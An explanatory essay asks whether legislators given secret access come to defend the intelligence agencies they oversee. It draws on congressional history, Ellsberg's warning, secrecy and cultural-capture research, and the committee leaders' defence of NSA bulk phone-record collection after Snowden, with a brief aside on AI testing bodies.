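# Do overseers who are given secret access come to defend what they oversee? Evidence from intelligence committees and AI testing bodies

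## What is the claim, and which overseers is it about?

The claim is that people who are given access to an organisation's secrets so that they can oversee it end up defending it. Critics have made this claim for half a century, mostly about the members of the United States Congress who oversee the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts communications) and the other American intelligence agencies. These legislators learn things that the public, the press and most of their colleagues are not allowed to know. They are among the few people outside the executive branch who know enough to contradict the agencies, so it matters whether they remain willing to do so.

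Some of the insiders agree with the critics. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee in 1985–86, wrote of past overseers "captivated, if not captured" by the people they supervised (Roll Call, *Intel Panels Are Making Original Doubts Come True*). His wording allows for a weak and a strong form of the charge. In the weak form, access makes overseers somewhat more favourable to the organisation than they would otherwise have been. They still ask hard questions and sometimes vote no, but they give the organisation the benefit of the doubt more often. In the strong form, access turns them into advocates who argue the organisation's case to colleagues and the public. A handful of overseers who rebelled would count against the strong form but leave the weak one largely unaffected.

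Both forms are about change, so a senator who admired the CIA before she joined the committee and admires it just as much afterwards is evidence for neither. Somebody who has read the files may also think well of a program because the program is good. The criticism holds only if access makes overseers more favourable than the facts they learned would justify.

### Congress before 1975

Congress created the CIA in 1947 and left its oversight to the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. Snider describes how this worked in *The Agency and the Hill*, a history of the CIA's dealings with Congress that the agency published in 2008. Each committee's chairman formed a small, unofficial subcommittee of colleagues he trusted, with one or two staff. The Senate Armed Services group met once in 1951. The subcommittees usually kept no transcripts. They had nowhere to store classified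 papers, so members returned documents to the CIA for safekeeping, along with any notes they had taken. The most sensitive matters did not reach even these meetings, because the director preferred to tell a chairman privately, at his office or home or over breakfast at the agency.

The legislators could have learned more about the CIA. "We couldn't get them to sit still and listen," recalled Walter Pforzheimer, the agency's first legislative counsel. In April 1956, the Senate debated a proposal by Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, for a joint committee of both chambers to oversee the agency. Mansfield asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the existing subcommittees met the CIA. Saltonstall replied that they met at least twice a year in one committee and once in the other. He added that CIA officials were not holding back, but that if he asked questions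 he might obtain "information which I personally would rather not have". Mansfield told the Senate that this answer was the whole story. The Senate rejected his proposal 59–27.

Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired Armed Services for most of the period, had written that year that if Congress had to take some matters "on faith" with any agency, it was the CIA. In 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed the four committees on Soviet strategic strength without telling them that the information came mainly from U-2 spy planes flying over the Soviet Union. They found out in 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Dulles apologised, and according to Snider's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, most of the members responded with understanding rather than anger.

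*Spies, Secrecy, and Democracy* (Wolfensberger, 2003) calls this arrangement "institutional oversight", a term it takes from Frank Smist, who wrote a book on Congress and intelligence. It means that the overseers act as supporters and advocates of the agencies. The period is weak evidence for the claim, because the chairmen had risen to their posts as supporters of a strong national defence before anybody briefed them on the CIA, and most of the briefings they then received told them little. Russell is a partial exception, since he told the Senate that he had asked Dulles searching questions about activities that chilled the marrow. John Warner, later a legislative counsel at the CIA, regretted how little the subcommittees had learned, because it meant "they could not be active defenders." Congress deferred to the CIA for a quarter of a century with very little access, so whatever effect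 access has on overseers, withholding it does not guarantee that they will be independent.

### The inquiries of 1975–76

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on the American antiwar movement. The story drew on matters in a 693-page internal compilation later known as the "family jewels". The compilation covered mail opening, break-ins, surveillance of Americans and drug experiments on unwitting subjects. Within weeks the Senate voted 82–4 for a special investigation under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, and gave no leader of the old CIA subcommittees a seat on it. The House set up its own inquiry in February 1975.

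Most of the old overseers had known nothing of these activities, but four had known something. Before his confirmation as director in 1973, William Colby told two senators and two congressmen about the compilation, and three of them took his word that the activities had stopped. The fourth, Lucien Nedzi, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence, asked to read it and did, but took no further action. The House then chose Nedzi to run its 1975 inquiry. When the *Times* reported in June what he had known, his fellow Democrats revolted. One of them, Michael Harrington, spoke of a general perception that Nedzi was a "co-opted congressman". Otis Pike of New York took over the inquiry.

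Nedzi's case is an early example of the charge in its modern form, that he had seen the secrets and kept quiet, but it is weak evidence that the secrets changed him. He had spent more than a year investigating the CIA's part in the Watergate affair, in what Snider considers the most thorough inquiry into possible CIA wrongdoing by any congressional committee up to then. In 1973 he told an interviewer that he found it "a bit unsettling" how undefined real congressional oversight remained. Snider says part of Nedzi's difficulty was that legislators had no precedent for what to do with such a document. The lack of precedent explains his silence about as well as co-optation does.

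Church's committee worked for 15 months and conducted more than 800 interviews. It concluded that the old overseers had known very little, that this had allowed many of the abuses to happen, and that the Senate needed a permanent intelligence committee. *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Raiford, 1976) quotes a statement in which Church blamed the agencies' "immunity from congressional oversight" for their failures and misdeeds. Pike's report also called for a permanent committee. The House voted 246–124 to suppress the report, but somebody leaked it to the press.

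The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Proposed Standing Committee on Intelligence Activities* (1976) includes the arguments against a new standing committee: it would be an overreaction, and taking intelligence away from Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary would cut those committees off from information they needed for their own work. The Senate still created its Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976, by 72 votes to 22. After its recent experience with the Pike Committee, the House waited until July 1977 to approve its own, by 227 votes to 171.

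The reformers believed that overseers knew too little and needed access to secrets, but they also saw a risk in granting it. The Senate limited members to eight years on the committee so that, as Snider explains, they would not serve long enough for the agencies to co-opt them. The House chose six years, and Church's bill would have applied a six-year limit to professional staff as well. In 2004, however, the Senate abolished its limit. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 had recommended this to promote experience among members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018).

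At least some CIA staff thought that access could work in the agency's favour. Nine days after the Senate vote, they sent the White House a working paper on the new committee. The director had not reviewed it. The CIA (1976) staff complained that the old overseers had been in no position to defend the agencies even against "patently ridiculous charges". A new committee, they wrote, "could prove a powerful asset, a powerful defender" once it knew intelligence programs thoroughly. The staff hoped for what critics fear, that a committee given access would come to defend the agencies. But the paper is evidence only of that hope, and a committee that rebuts a ridiculous charge because it knows the facts is doing its job.

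### Who sits on the committees, and what being read in involves

The Senate committee has up to fifteen members. Its founding resolution, printed as amended in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, provides for two members from each of four committees with a stake in intelligence (Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary) and up to seven from the Senate at large. The majority party has a one-vote margin. The House committee began with thirteen members, nine Democrats and four Republicans. Before 1975, about ten or twelve legislators had access to CIA information at any one time. The two new committees raised that number to 28 and had sizeable staffs.

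In both chambers, party leaders pick the members of the intelligence committees, whereas party caucuses nominate the members of ordinary committees. Wolfensberger thinks the leaders wanted to keep out "loose cannons (and loose lips)". So members have been screened for reliability before they see any secrets, which makes it harder to tell later how access to secrets affected them.

Someone is "read in" when they are formally admitted to a secret program, usually after signing a promise not to disclose it. The Senate committee's staff must have a security clearance and make this promise in writing and under oath, and it still binds them after they leave the job. Senators gain access by being appointed to the committee, but the resolution bars them from disclosing classified information the committee holds until the committee has voted to release it. Any member can demand such a vote, and the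 committee must then meet within five days. If it votes to publish and the president objects in writing, the matter can go to the full Senate, which debates it behind closed doors. A senator who thinks a program is unlawful can therefore argue, vote and force others to vote, but she cannot tell her constituents about it on her own.

She may not be able to tell her colleagues much either. Under the House committee's rules, other House members need its permission to see its classified records. In June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden disclosed NSA surveillance, Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, asked the committee for information. He wrote three more times in July. Roll Call reports that he had received no answer when the House voted that month on whether to end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

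The number of people given access also varies. When the whole committee hears a briefing, members of both parties can compare reactions, cleared staff can check the details, and a member with doubts may find an ally. The agencies have often asked for narrower access, and the committees, in their early years, were usually willing to let fewer people see the most sensitive material or to let the CIA keep the documents. The best-known form of narrow access is the "Gang of Eight" briefing, for the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

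In April 1974, Colby told Nedzi's subcommittee in closed session about CIA propaganda against Salvador Allende in Chile's 1970 election. He told only Nedzi that the agency, on President Nixon's orders, had also explored a military coup. Nedzi could not discuss this more serious fact with the colleagues who were supposed to oversee the CIA with him. A leader in that position has the agency's account of a program and very little to check it against.

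### Identification, deference and capture

People in this debate often use three words interchangeably. *Identification* means that an overseer comes to see herself as one of the organisation's people and adopts its aims. *Deference* means that she accepts the organisation's judgement when her job is to form her own. *Capture* is broader and means that she serves the interests of those she oversees, whether because of money, career prospects, dependence on them for information, or identification. Mansfield once held up Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as his model for overseeing the CIA. By the time Congress abolished the committee in 1977, it had a reputation for being too cosy with the nuclear power industry.

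An overseer can defer to an agency without identifying with it, or the reverse. Suppose two senators must vote on a surveillance program. One dislikes the NSA but defers to it. She has no engineer on her staff and no way to test the agency's figures, so she accepts them and votes yes. The other identifies with the NSA. He has sat on the committee for ten years and says "we" when he means the agency, but he votes no because he thinks the program will disgrace an institution he loves.

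John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1971, acted much like the second senator. That year he made sure that several bills to rein in the CIA did not pass. He also privately warned the agency's director that it should get out of its secret war in Laos, or Congress might curtail its activities around the world and he might be unable to prevent it. This doesn't show what Stennis felt about the CIA, but he certainly protected it, and he did not simply accept its view of what it should be doing.

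The same question now arises for bodies that test AI models before release, including Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and private evaluators. They too need access to secrets to do their work, though in their case the secrets belong to companies. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests before release, so if access does shift the testers' judgement, few people could notice.

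## How could access to secrets change an overseer's judgement?

Former insiders and psychologists have suggested ways that knowing secrets, or spending time with the people who keep them, could change an overseer's judgement. Some of these would lead her to defer to an agency she doesn't particularly like, while others would lead her to identify with it. Money and the promise of a job can also make an overseer more lenient, but they can do so whether or not she has access to secrets.

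### Ellsberg's warning

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government for the first time, sought advice on the Vietnam War from Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg was a respected analyst of the war who had worked for the Pentagon and for RAND, a research institute that advised it. Three years later he would leak the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the war. Ellsberg also told Kissinger how greater access to secrets would affect him. Kissinger had handled top secret material as a consultant, but he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty higher clearances. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints this advice from Ellsberg's memoir.

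Ellsberg said that a newly cleared official is exhilarated at first. Almost as quickly, he feels like a fool for having spent years criticising presidents' decisions without knowing what the presidents knew. After about two weeks, he gets used to reading secret reports every day, forgets that he ever lacked them, and comes to think that people without access are fools. He takes another two or three years to learn that the reports leave out a great deal, are often inaccurate, and can mislead him as badly as a newspaper can.

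By then the official has stopped listening to outsiders. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he had to ask himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" This was so tiring that he gave it up. He also had to lie to outsiders to protect what he knew, so he came to think of them mainly as people to manage. Ellsberg said he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. In *Secrets*, he recalls ending the speech by comparing secret information to the potion with which Circe turned shipwrecked men into swine.

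The same could happen to a legislator. Suppose a civil liberties lawyer tells a senator that a surveillance program has never stopped an attack. She has read a classified list of cases in which the agency says the program helped. She can't show the lawyer the list, so she never hears how he would answer it, and she can easily assume that he would change his mind if he saw it. If she treats reporters, outside engineers and uncleared colleagues the same way, she will weigh arguments only from people who have seen the files, many of whom work for the agency. She may feel no loyalty to the agency and still have stopped listening to most of the people who disagree with it.

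The evidence for this chain is one man's observation of himself and his colleagues. Ellsberg published his memoir more than thirty years after the conversation, when he had long been a prominent critic of government secrecy. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review that finds much to admire in the book, warns that his understanding of his relations with other people is "at least open to question", citing an episode involving Kissinger. Ellsberg himself turned against the war despite holding these clearances. He was also describing executive officials who read secret reports daily, whereas a committee member reads them between other duties and has to answer to voters and uncleared colleagues.

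Ellsberg's account also fits badly with the assumption behind the Senate's old eight-year limit on committee service, which was that agencies co-opt members gradually. If he was right, secret documents impress a member most in her first few years, and the limit would have removed her well after she had learned their flaws. But she would have stopped listening to outsiders early on and not started again. So one would expect veterans to be more sceptical of the files than newcomers are, but no better at listening to the agency's critics.

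### Does a "secret" label make information look better?

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested a simpler idea, that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb, or heuristic, for judging how good information is. In the first of the three experiments summarised in the abstract, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

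The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers told participants that one paper, chosen at random, had once been classified and that the other had always been public. According to the researchers' account, quoted in the blog post *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

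The effect was modest. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports an average rating of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. A reader commented under her post that the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

In the third experiment, participants again rated a National Security Council document more highly when they believed it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions based on secret information. The same reader gives a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between people's ratings of information and their ratings of decisions. These figures imply a sample of only about fifty people.

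This last finding matters most for oversight, because overseers judge other people's decisions. If a decision looks wiser merely because it was based on secret information, an agency's director has an advantage before the committee has examined that information.

One reader of Richey's post, who signed himself Dick Heuer, objected to calling this a bias, because classified reports might be more reliable than newspaper reports and so deserve more trust. Another reader replied that the participants had judged the same material under different labels. The experiment shows that people respond to the label, since nothing else differed, but it doesn't show that they would do worse by relying on the label in ordinary life, where secret reports might be better on average.

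Even people inside the agencies dispute whether secret reports are better than open sources. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mercado (2005) complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume covertly acquired information is superior. He argued that open sources often equal or surpass it on subjects such as terrorism and weapons proliferation. Even if secret reports are better on average, the "secret" label is little use to a committee member comparing two classified documents.

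The rule of thumb applies to all secret information, so it would also lead an overseer to give more weight to a classified internal audit that found an agency breaking the law. It leads to deference only if most of the secret material an overseer sees supports the agency. That is plausible when the agency writes and selects most of the material, but the experiments did not test it.

In 2013, many people were debating whether the value of the NSA's secret information justified the loss of privacy. Drawing on their finding, the three psychologists warned in The New York Times that people tend to overestimate that value because the information is secret. The warning is reasonable, but their experiments compared documents with different labels, so they could not show how much anyone was overrating the NSA's evidence.

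Later survey experiments have studied how the public reacts to secrecy, without repeating the original design. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two, both on nationally representative samples. It argues that when unnamed officials disclose parts of a secret policy, people infer that the policy is succeeding and become more willing to support the use of force. Respondents in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, however, generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely, and less tolerant when a government wanted to avoid criticism at home. These results are compatible with the secrecy heuristic, because people can trust secret information and still object to governments acting in secret. A senator could believe everything the NSA tells her about a program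 and still think the public should know it exists.

### Belonging

The secrecy heuristic concerns trust in documents. An overseer might also come to trust the people who supply the documents, because she feels she is one of them.

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to. Everybody belongs to several groups at once, and the one most prominent in a given situation has the most influence on what they think and do. A senator is a member of her party, a representative of her state and perhaps a former prosecutor. In a closed briefing, she may see herself mainly as one of the people allowed in the room.

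People tend to favour their own group, even when it was formed at random or by some trivial attribute. When researchers sort strangers into such groups and have them share out money or play games that require trust, participants typically give more to members of their own group, punish them less and trust them more. Trainees in a Swiss military programme for officers also trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. The programme had assigned them to platoons at random, so the difference can't have arisen because trainees chose to join people like themselves.

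James Kwak, a law professor, applied this research to American bank regulators. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why federal agencies so often adopted the banks' preferred policies in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Self-interest may explain part of it, but many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak thinks that social pressures helped to persuade them, and he calls this "cultural capture". He describes three such pressures:

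- **Identity.** Regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group.
- **Status.** They are more likely to adopt the positions of people they look up to, whether for their wealth, their intellect or their social standing.
- **Relationships.** They are more likely to adopt the positions of people in their social networks.

Kwak illustrates the role of identity with a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was from the bureau. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they came from the bank's regulator. Large banks usually have employees of their main regulator working on site, and this employee evidently saw the bank's staff as colleagues and the bureau's staff as visitors.

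Kwak's evidence on status comes mostly from economic games. In one, experimenters named some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. People also imitate those they admire in matters unrelated to the reason they admire them. Kwak thinks this mattered for regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models. They had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a new theory that famous economists supported. A senator faces a similar choice when NSA engineers explain how their safeguards work and she cannot check the explanation.

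Access could also change an overseer's judgement through relationships. In one study, supermarket cashiers were influenced by the productivity of colleagues who sat behind them and could watch them work, but only if they often shared shifts. Steve Waldman, a finance blogger, described a milder influence after senior Treasury officials invited him to a meeting in 2009. The only material benefit on offer was cookies, but he left more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

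Consumer groups can meet regulators, but they lack the money and staff to visit often enough to form the relationships that banks do. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives trading estimated that more than 90 per cent of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations. Secrecy makes this imbalance worse because a program's outside opponents cannot attend classified briefings. A committee member may spend years with an intelligence agency's officials and never discuss a program's details with an informed opponent from outside government. Lester (2015), in *Congress and Oppositional Oversight*, thinks the relationship between Congress and the intelligence agencies "can be termed a collaboration", even though it grew out of conflict.

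Sharing a secret may itself bring people closer. *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) reports three studies of more than 600 people who were keeping over 10,000 secrets for others. Being confided in was a burden but also benefited the relationship. The closer people were to the person who had confided in them, the more their minds wandered to the secret, and this predicted greater feelings of intimacy. A friend's confidence is little like a formal briefing required by law, but it is more like what happened before 1975, when CIA directors told committee chairmen things over breakfast.

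Kwak lists conditions under which cultural capture should matter most. Some clearly apply to intelligence oversight, where the work has a social purpose that an overseer can easily share and the issues are technically complex. He also expects more capture where regulators resemble the people they regulate and share many social ties with them. That condition fits members of Congress less well, because most are career politicians who have never worked for an intelligence agency and who depend on voters to keep their jobs. It would better fit committee staff who have come from the agencies.

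Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that his theory is hard to prove because so many causes feed into any regulatory decision that the effect is hard to isolate. A regulator who likes bankers, for example, may also have heard good arguments from them. Kwak also contrasts bank regulators with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. If identity explains why those officials resist industry, they already had that identity when they were hired, so a regulator's sympathies may owe as much to recruitment as to experience on the job.

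The concept of cultural capture is also unsettled. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 publications, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms. The review defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the organisations they regulate and push other viewpoints aside. It proposes 33 behavioural indicators to help researchers measure cultural capture more consistently.

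### The cost of getting in

People may also value a group more because it was hard to join. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this on female college students who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. Some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter before they could join. Others read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to a deliberately dull recording, which they thought was a live meeting of the group. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion and its members more favourably than the others did.

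Aronson and Mills explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. People don't like to admit that they humiliated themselves to join a boring group, so they decide that the group is interesting. Critics suggested other explanations, such as relief that the reading was over or excitement at its content. In 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson replaced the reading with electric shocks and gave some participants the same shocks without presenting them as an initiation. Stronger shocks made people like the group more only when the shocks were presented as an initiation, which is hard to explain by relief alone.

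The effect has held up less well outside the laboratory. Hein Lodewijkx and Jef Syroit studied initiations into a real student society in the Netherlands in the 1990s and did not find that harsher treatment made new members like the group more. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed several sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and reported in 2022 that hazing did little to increase solidarity. Cognitive dissonance theory also predicts that people who feel free to refuse to write an essay against their own views will change their attitudes more than people who feel they have no choice, but a 2024 replication across 39 laboratories did not find this difference.

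Even if the effect is real, it is not obvious what hardship an overseer goes through to gain access. A senator gains access by appointment, which is more an honour than a hardship. Committee staff go through more, because they need security clearances and must swear lifelong oaths of secrecy. The greater hardship may come afterwards, when an overseer has to stay silent about her work while outsiders accuse her of doing nothing. She could ease that discomfort by deciding that the program deserves her silence, but she could also grow angry at the agency that imposes it. An overseer who has approved a program has a more direct reason to defend it, because admitting that it is bad means admitting her own mistake.

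### Would any of this change a senator's mind?

Of these explanations, only belonging has been tested on professional overseers, in field studies of auditors and bank supervisors. The evidence for the secrecy heuristic comes from experiments on people who were not legislators, and the evidence for the initiation effect comes mostly from students. Ellsberg was an insider with unusually good access, but nobody has tested his warning systematically.

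The participants in the secrecy experiments read a document or two and had nothing at stake. A committee member reads many documents from the same agencies. Her staff can check some of them, and colleagues from the other party may interpret them differently. She may also have seen an agency's confident predictions turn out to be wrong. With practice, she could stop giving documents extra weight because they are classified, as Ellsberg expected, or she could start giving them even more. An hour-long experiment cannot show which of these happens.

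Changing a senator's vote also takes much more than getting her to rate a document slightly higher, because her party, her voters and her views on privacy influence her vote too. A shift of half a point on an eleven-point scale might decide the vote of a senator who was nearly undecided, but it would probably have no effect on a committed opponent of surveillance. That fits the weak form of the charge. For overseers to become the agency's advocates, as the strong form claims, small effects would have to build up over years, or a sense of belonging would have to outweigh these other influences.

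The experimenters assigned the labels at random, so they could attribute the difference in ratings to the label. Party leaders do not choose intelligence committee members at random, so no experiment on other people can settle whether a senator who defends the NSA was inclined to do so before she saw any secrets. To find out whether the secrets changed her, one has to compare what she said and did before and after.

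## What did the intelligence committee leaders do after the Snowden disclosures?

In June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. The order was part of a program that had run since 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a national security investigation. The NSA used the program to collect records of Americans' domestic and international calls in bulk. The records showed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Analysts had to start each search from a phone number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, renewed the program every 90 days.

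The intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers had received regular reports and briefings on the program, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 1631, the FISA Improvements Act* (2013). The Senate intelligence committee knew of NSA violations of the program's rules, including some that emerged in 2009, and had concluded that they were unintentional. Before the leak, it had also considered leaving the records with the phone companies but decided that this would not meet the agencies' needs.

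Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, chaired the Senate committee, and Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, was its vice chairman. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, chaired the House committee, and Dutch Ruppersberger of Maryland was its senior Democrat. All four defended the program. They explained what it collected and under what rules, vouched for it on matters outsiders could not check, and campaigned to win votes or public support for it. Explaining a program is part of an overseer's job, and an overseer who has read the files can hardly avoid either vouching for it or declining to when reporters ask whether it works. Campaigning is more of a choice, so it is better evidence for the strong form of the charge, that access turns overseers into advocates.

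### The first press appearances

Feinstein and Chambliss responded on 6 June with the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Feinstein, Chambliss Statement on NSA Phone Records Program* (2013). Most of the statement explains the program. The senators said that the order did not let the government listen to calls, which would require a specific court order. They also vouched for the program, saying that the agencies had successfully used "FISA authorities" to identify terrorists and that these activities had to continue. FISA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, covers much more than phone records, so a reader could not tell how much the phone records had contributed to this success.

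They spoke to reporters at the Capitol the same day. Talking Points Memo's *'It's Called Protecting America'* takes its title from Feinstein's answer. She said that she read intelligence carefully and knew that people were trying to attack the country. Raw Story's *Sens Feinstein and Chambliss defend NSA spying on telephone metadata* (2013) reports that she also said the leaked order appeared to be a routine three-month renewal by the court, and that the program was therefore lawful. She was relying on the judges more than on the NSA for that legal conclusion, although the judges normally heard only the government's side.

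Chambliss said that the program had gathered significant information "on bad guys, but only on bad guys". He may have meant what analysts found when they searched the records, because the records themselves covered millions of ordinary customers. He added that, to his knowledge, no citizen had ever complained, according to TheBlaze's *Intelligence Cmte Leaders NSA Has Been Collecting Verizon Phone Records* (2013), but citizens could not have complained about a program they didn't know existed. Ellsberg warned that people with clearances forget what it is like not to have them. Chambliss's remark about complaints sounds like an example, though he made it offhand at an impromptu press conference.

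A week later the Senate committee held a closed briefing for all senators. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *After Closed Door Meeting Senators Toe NSA Line* (2013), Feinstein said as she left that the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, wanted to be exact about the cases in which the program had stopped an attack, and that senators should have the details by Monday. Her committee had received earlier briefings on the program's effectiveness, so she may have had evidence when she vouched for it. But the NSA was still preparing its account of individual cases a week after she had told the public that the program protected America.

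### The House hearing and the fifty plots

The House Intelligence Committee held a rare open hearing on 18 June. It announced the topic in advance as "How Disclosed NSA Programs Protect Americans, and Why Disclosure Aids Our Adversaries" (House Intelligence Committee, 2013). The committee thus treated it as settled that the programs protected Americans, when many people were asking whether they did so at all.

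Rogers opened the hearing by saying that people at the NSA had faced constant claims that they were spying on Americans, "all of them wrong". He thanked Alexander for his patriotism, asked him to thank his staff, and said the two of them had talked over the previous week about how to publicise the programs' successes without harming current operations. Ruppersberger said that the NSA was in his district and that its employees worried the public thought they were doing something wrong. He said the programs had helped to prevent dozens of terrorist attacks, many of them on American soil.

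The witnesses did most of the explaining. The NSA's deputy director, Chris Inglis, said that in 2012 the agency had approved fewer than 300 phone numbers as starting points for searches, and that only 22 people could approve them. The committee deserves some credit for getting this useful information to the public for the first time.

Alexander then said that information from the phone records program and a second program had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events in over 20 countries since 2001, a figure that people remembered. The second program, under Section 702 of FISA, collects the content of calls and emails of foreigners abroad, and he said that it had contributed to over 90 per cent of the cases. He said that at least ten cases involved threats inside the United States and that the phone records had contributed to the vast majority, apparently of those ten. So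 the phone records may have contributed to about ten cases, and Alexander did not say how much.

Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, described four of the cases:

- **A plot to bomb the New York subway.** The investigation began with an email that the NSA had intercepted under Section 702. The phone records later supplied a number for one of the conspirators that the FBI had not known.
- **A plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange.** Joyce credited Section 702.
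- **A plot against a Danish newspaper.** He again credited Section 702.
- **An investigation that the FBI had closed.** The FBI had looked into a man shortly after September 11 and found no link to terrorism. The phone records later showed that he had indirect contact with a known terrorist overseas, so the FBI reopened the case. Joyce did not say what the man had been planning.

The phone records program, the one Americans were arguing about, provided the lead only in the last case. The NSA had been more careful in its talking points, published in Techdirt's *Leaked* (2013), which credited the phone records with helping to thwart "at least one" major attack. Yet DVIDS's *NSA Chief Urges Public Debate of Terrorist Surveillance* shows that Alexander had told Senate appropriators about "dozens of terrorist events" before the House hearing. Later that summer, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Confirms Dragnet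 Phone Records Collection* reported that the phone records had been key to stopping only one plot.

The claim had narrowed by November, when Feinstein wrote that the phone records had "played a role in stopping roughly a dozen terror incidents in the United States". This is close to Alexander's breakdown, but records can play a role without being essential, and two expert reviews later found little evidence that they had been essential to stopping any attack.

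Rogers and Ruppersberger had promised to declassify cases in which the programs had thwarted attacks. Rogers said on CNN that Americans would change their minds if they could see how many plots had been stopped, according to Nextgov's *Congress Turns to Intel Committees as Members Seek Details on Data Collection*. Overseers should usually want the public to see evidence, but these two asked only for successes. A list of successes cannot show how often the program produced nothing, or whether the FBI could have obtained the same phone number with an ordinary request to a phone company.

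### What had other members of Congress been told?

Feinstein and Chambliss said in their first statement that detailed information had been available to all members of Congress before each vote to renew the law. If so, all of Congress had knowingly accepted the program, and the committees were defending a decision their colleagues shared.

Some of those colleagues said they had known nothing. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said lawmakers had been "kept totally in the dark". Ron DeSantis, then a new Republican congressman from Florida, said he first heard of the programs at a closed briefing that June. But Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, said that members who skipped the many meetings on offer should not complain that they were uninformed. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, complained to Nextgov that members could see the secret material but had to make sense of it without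 staff or lawyers.

Reid's reply does not settle what happened in the House. In 2011, before Congress voted to renew Section 215, the executive branch prepared a classified overview of the program for legislators outside the intelligence committees. All senators appear to have had access to the Senate's version. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican who had entered Congress that year, said the House committee had confirmed to him that it never told other members about the House version. Common Dreams, citing the *Guardian*, adds that none of the members elected with him whom he had asked remembered seeing it. Amash suspected that the committee had held it back to make sure the law passed. He offered no direct evidence of that motive, and a mistake by the staff would have had the same effect. In November the Senate committee's report said that every senator had been given access before the votes.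 It did not say the same about House members, though a Senate report had no particular reason to.

Members who asked for documents after the leak also had little success. Griffith's four requests went unanswered before the July vote. Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, asked the House committee for information in June. Four weeks later, Rogers told him by letter that the committee had refused "by voice vote". Roll Call points out that the committee's own rules required a recorded vote, which would have shown how each member voted.

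Angus King, a Maine independent on the Senate committee, thought critics had misunderstood its role. He rejected the idea that its members were ambassadors for the agencies, because that implied they worked for the agencies rather than the public. He thought they acted on behalf of their colleagues, much as the health committee does on health, and said he had seen sharp and sceptical questioning in the committee from both parties. One weakness in his comparison is that a senator who distrusts the health committee can consult doctors, hospitals and academic journals, while a House member who distrusted the intelligence committee had to ask that committee for the files. Caution about secrets might explain why the committee refused some requests, but not why members never heard of an overview that the executive branch had written for them.

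### The Amash amendment

In July Amash and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, tried to end the program with an amendment to the defence spending bill that would have barred the NSA from using Section 215 to collect records of people who were not under investigation. The day before the vote, Feinstein and Chambliss issued a joint statement calling such amendments "unwise". They wanted the debate to continue in the intelligence and judiciary committees, and said their own committee was looking for ways to add privacy protections without making the program less effective, according to The Hill's *Senate Intel leaders slam House measure to cut NSA surveillance funds*. They also said the program had helped disrupt numerous terrorist attacks, according to Techdirt's *NSA Defenders In The Senate Flip Out Over Amash Amendment*.

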